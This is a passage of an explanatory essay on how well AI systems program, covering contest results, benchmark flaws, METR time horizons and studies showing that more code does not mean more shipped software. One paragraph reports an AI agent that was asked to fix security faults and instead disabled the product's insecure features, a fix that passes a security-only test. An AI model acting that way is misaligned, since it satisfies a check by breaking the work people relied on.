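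AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49 when applied twice. Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve's search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for moves, and calls this result AlphaEvolve's Move 37 moment.

AlphaEvolve's search is similar to a game-playing program's, but its language models don't learn from the search. Their ability to suggest promising changes comes from earlier training, much of it on text and code that people wrote. AlphaEvolve also can't start until someone has written a program to score its attempts, which for many ordinary programs would be the hardest part.

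### From the middle of the field to a perfect score

Contest programming meets the conditions of a game almost completely, because it has full specifications and hidden tests. In 2022 DeepMind reported that AlphaCode ranked, on average, in the top 54 per cent in contests on the site Codeforces, about the level of the median competitor.

Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, worked through some of its problems and called the result "absolutely astounding". One problem concerns singers on a concert tour. Once the solver has stripped away the story, what remains is a set of equations like these, in which the solver has to find w, x, y and z:

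```
 w + 2x + 3y + 4z = 20
4w +  x + 2y + 3z = 17
3w + 4x +  y + 2z = 18
2w + 3x + 4y +  z = 15
```

The standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, but a shortcut starts by adding all four equations. This gives ten times the sum of the unknowns, so the sum is 7. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 4w − 7 = −3, so w is 1. The same step gives x = 2, y = 1 and z = 3. The shortcut takes time proportional only to the number of unknowns, and AlphaCode found a method that is equally fast.

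Aaronson knew AlphaCode's limits, but he thought complaining about them was like criticising the grammar of a dog that could hold a conversation. AlphaCode had trained on tens of thousands of contest problems and millions of solutions, and it solved only about a third of its test problems. For each problem, it generated about a million candidate programs, ran them on the examples in the problem statement to discard most of them, and then had to choose among the thousands left.

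More worryingly, a colleague of his observed that the number of candidates might grow exponentially with the length of the program. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each line right. It would write a correct 20-line program about once in a million attempts, and a correct 40-line program about once in a trillion. If models still worked like this, long programs would be out of reach.

Later models needed far fewer attempts. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of them on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. The first, a version of o1, used a strategy that engineers had designed for generating, grouping and selecting solutions. It scored 213 points within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The later o3 scored about 396, enough for gold, without any such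 strategy. During reinforcement learning, it had learned to write a slow, simple program to check the answers of its fast one. Programmers often do this, and it means o3 had begun to make some of its own tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems set at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, within the five-hour limit. The best human team solved 11. GPT-5 produced 11 of the solutions, and an experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for this contest. The models were therefore not specialists like AlphaDev, but they had presumably practised on many similar problems.

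These results fit the view of Togelius and his colleagues well, since progress was very fast where scoring was automatic. They also challenge it, because a contest problem usually requires an idea that isn't in the problem statement. Practice can make such ideas easier to find, as it does for people, but finding them is still problem solving. A better objection to treating contests as a test of general problem solving is that someone else has already done part of the work.

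A professional developer made that objection in the comments on Aaronson's post. He wrote that his most common struggle was working out which problem the customer wanted solved, not finding an algorithm. Aaronson agreed that this was a huge part of practical software development and would probably be harder for AI. Another commenter argued that AlphaCode still relied on people for judgment, because it depended on examples it could not have come up with itself.

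### Incomplete requests and faulty tests

SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real projects, was meant to be closer to real work. It checks a model's fix with tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. Those tests can reject a correct fix if it differs from the original in a way that the bug's description didn't specify.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that people had already screened. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way, and others checked for features not requested in the problem description. One test looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

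The auditors chose problems with high failure rates, so the same proportion probably doesn't apply to the other 362. But even if those had no flaws, about one problem in six overall would have been unfair. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. Later in 2026 it audited that set too, which made sense because its tests also come from real projects.

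A program can also pass fair tests and still be unacceptable. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench to review AI-written programs that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, while a score based only on tests would have counted them all as successes. The programs came from models of 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

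Willison (2026) quotes an account of a similar case on his blog, in which a team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the faults found in a security review. Astra went through the whole product and turned off the insecure features. The team presumably didn't say that the product had to keep working, because no human programmer would need to be told. Astra had marked the features to be turned back on after the fixes, so it may have meant this to be temporary. It would still have passed a test that only checked for security holes.

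Some evidence suggests that models can also succeed where no test can mark their work. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) describes using AI, without looking at the code, to make four computer games that he enjoyed playing. Earlier models had produced things that looked like games but weren't much fun. He had doubted that any model could design an enjoyable game until he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a game "a LOT more fun" and it did.

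No program can compute how much fun a game is. Willison is only one judge, and an enthusiastic one, who says he doesn't know game design well, while models have been trained on a lot of writing about it. Developers also train models on human ratings, which are a slower and vaguer kind of score. Even so, his experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are helpless without clear goals and immediate feedback.

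### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress on longer tasks, most of them in software. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then tests how often a model succeeds. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The calculation fits a curve of this form:

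chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 0.6, the model should complete about 77 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

METR estimates that the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it has too few long tasks to measure beyond that. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

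That growth is far too large for flaws in the measure to explain, and it removes the worry about 20-line programs. But a horizon of 16 hours does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two days. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the times were generally new to the task. An employee who already knows the company's software may need much less time than METR would assign to the same work.

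METR (2026), a note on two programming tasks, shows how much can depend on whether a task has a specification. Its author was looking for very difficult tasks for AI agents and thought of recreating two card-based video games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text programs. He then listed several reasons these games are especially easy for an AI system to implement. They already exist, so the agent doesn't have to invent a game and make it fun. Their rules are well defined, most of what a player needs to know is text, quick reactions don't matter, and fans have documented them thoroughly.

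The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust had the same advantage on a much larger scale. A port translates existing software into another language, so the old code fully specifies what the new code has to do. Anyone unsure how the new program should handle some input can run the old one and see. Nobody has to interview customers or decide what the product should be.

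Translating a large program is still difficult because every part has to work with all the others, and it would take people a long time. The Bun translation shows that the size of a program is no longer the main obstacle for AI. It gives little evidence of whether a model could have decided what Bun should do, which is closer to what Brooks called the essential difficulty of software.

### More code than finished software

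If programming at work were like a contest, faster coding should lead to a similar increase in finished software. Early estimates of AI's effect were small or contradictory. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. In their published data, the resulting increase in code contributions was only 3.6 per cent. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

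METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but no longer trusts the results. METR (2026) reports that by early 2026 more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then.

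*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

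Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise could have other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. The exact size of the effect is doubtful because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically uncertain effects for adoption.

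The developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. But people had trouble checking it all:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
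| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-written code may also take more effort to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

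The share of changes that the company later reversed did not go up. This is mildly reassuring, but some faults take a long time to show, and others never lead to a reversal. He and his colleagues caution that their figures don't show how much the added code accomplished.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

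| Output per developer | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage from writing code to releasing software. Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links, meaning that a production process can't run much faster than the stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, that implies:

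output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−⅓</sup>

If human effort stays at 1 and the amount of code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to at most 1.26. On this model, hardly anyone would notice if AI became far better at writing code, unless it also took over some of the later stages.

A count of releases may understate the gain, because each release can contain more than before. But sales and download figures don't suggest a large increase in useful software either. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these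 apps are poor or people haven't discovered them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as most invoice programs.

### Ability, knowledge or slow organisations

Neither set of data shows that models can't solve the problems they are given. The most direct explanation for the gap between commits and releases is that people still have to review changes, agree on what to release and persuade someone to use it, and faster models don't remove those steps. The firm's developers took ten months to double their output even with unlimited access to the tools, and much of the gain came only as they used AI more.

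Slow review can be a symptom of weak reasoning or missing knowledge in the model, as well as an organisational problem. People review code because it may be wrong, and they could approve it much faster if they had good reason to trust it. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved more changes without comment and reversals didn't rise. This suggests that some of the earlier checking was unnecessary, but it could also mean that the faults haven't surfaced yet.

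Knowledge probably matters more in old software. In projects the firm had started since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent. In older projects the estimated gain was 12 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Naur would have expected this, since old programs depend heavily on understanding that nobody wrote down. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so the difference may come partly from languages and tools that suit AI better.

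The case that AI agents lack problem-solving ability rests more on observed failures than on output figures. The Odoo agents sometimes ignored rules they had been given, and it isn't clear that more background information or a faster manager would have fixed that. But those agents used models from 2025, and the failures may be rarer now.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A company could randomly assign 100 requests for changes to an old program to different conditions, then count how many of the changes its staff still use, without serious faults, three months later. In one condition, the engineers who know the program best would give the agent a full account of its history and purpose. In another, the agent would get no account, but a qualified person would review its work within the hour. Skilled programmers from outside the company would handle similar requests under the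 same conditions.

Suppose agents normally succeed with 30 per cent of the requests. If the written account raised that to 70 per cent and fast review raised it only to 35, the main obstacle would be missing knowledge. The reverse result would point to slow organisation. If agents still failed with both kinds of help while the outside programmers succeeded, the agents would be missing some problem-solving ability, or perhaps the kind of understanding that Naur thought no document could pass on. Giving the agents several weeks to work on the program before the next batch of requests would help distinguish the two.
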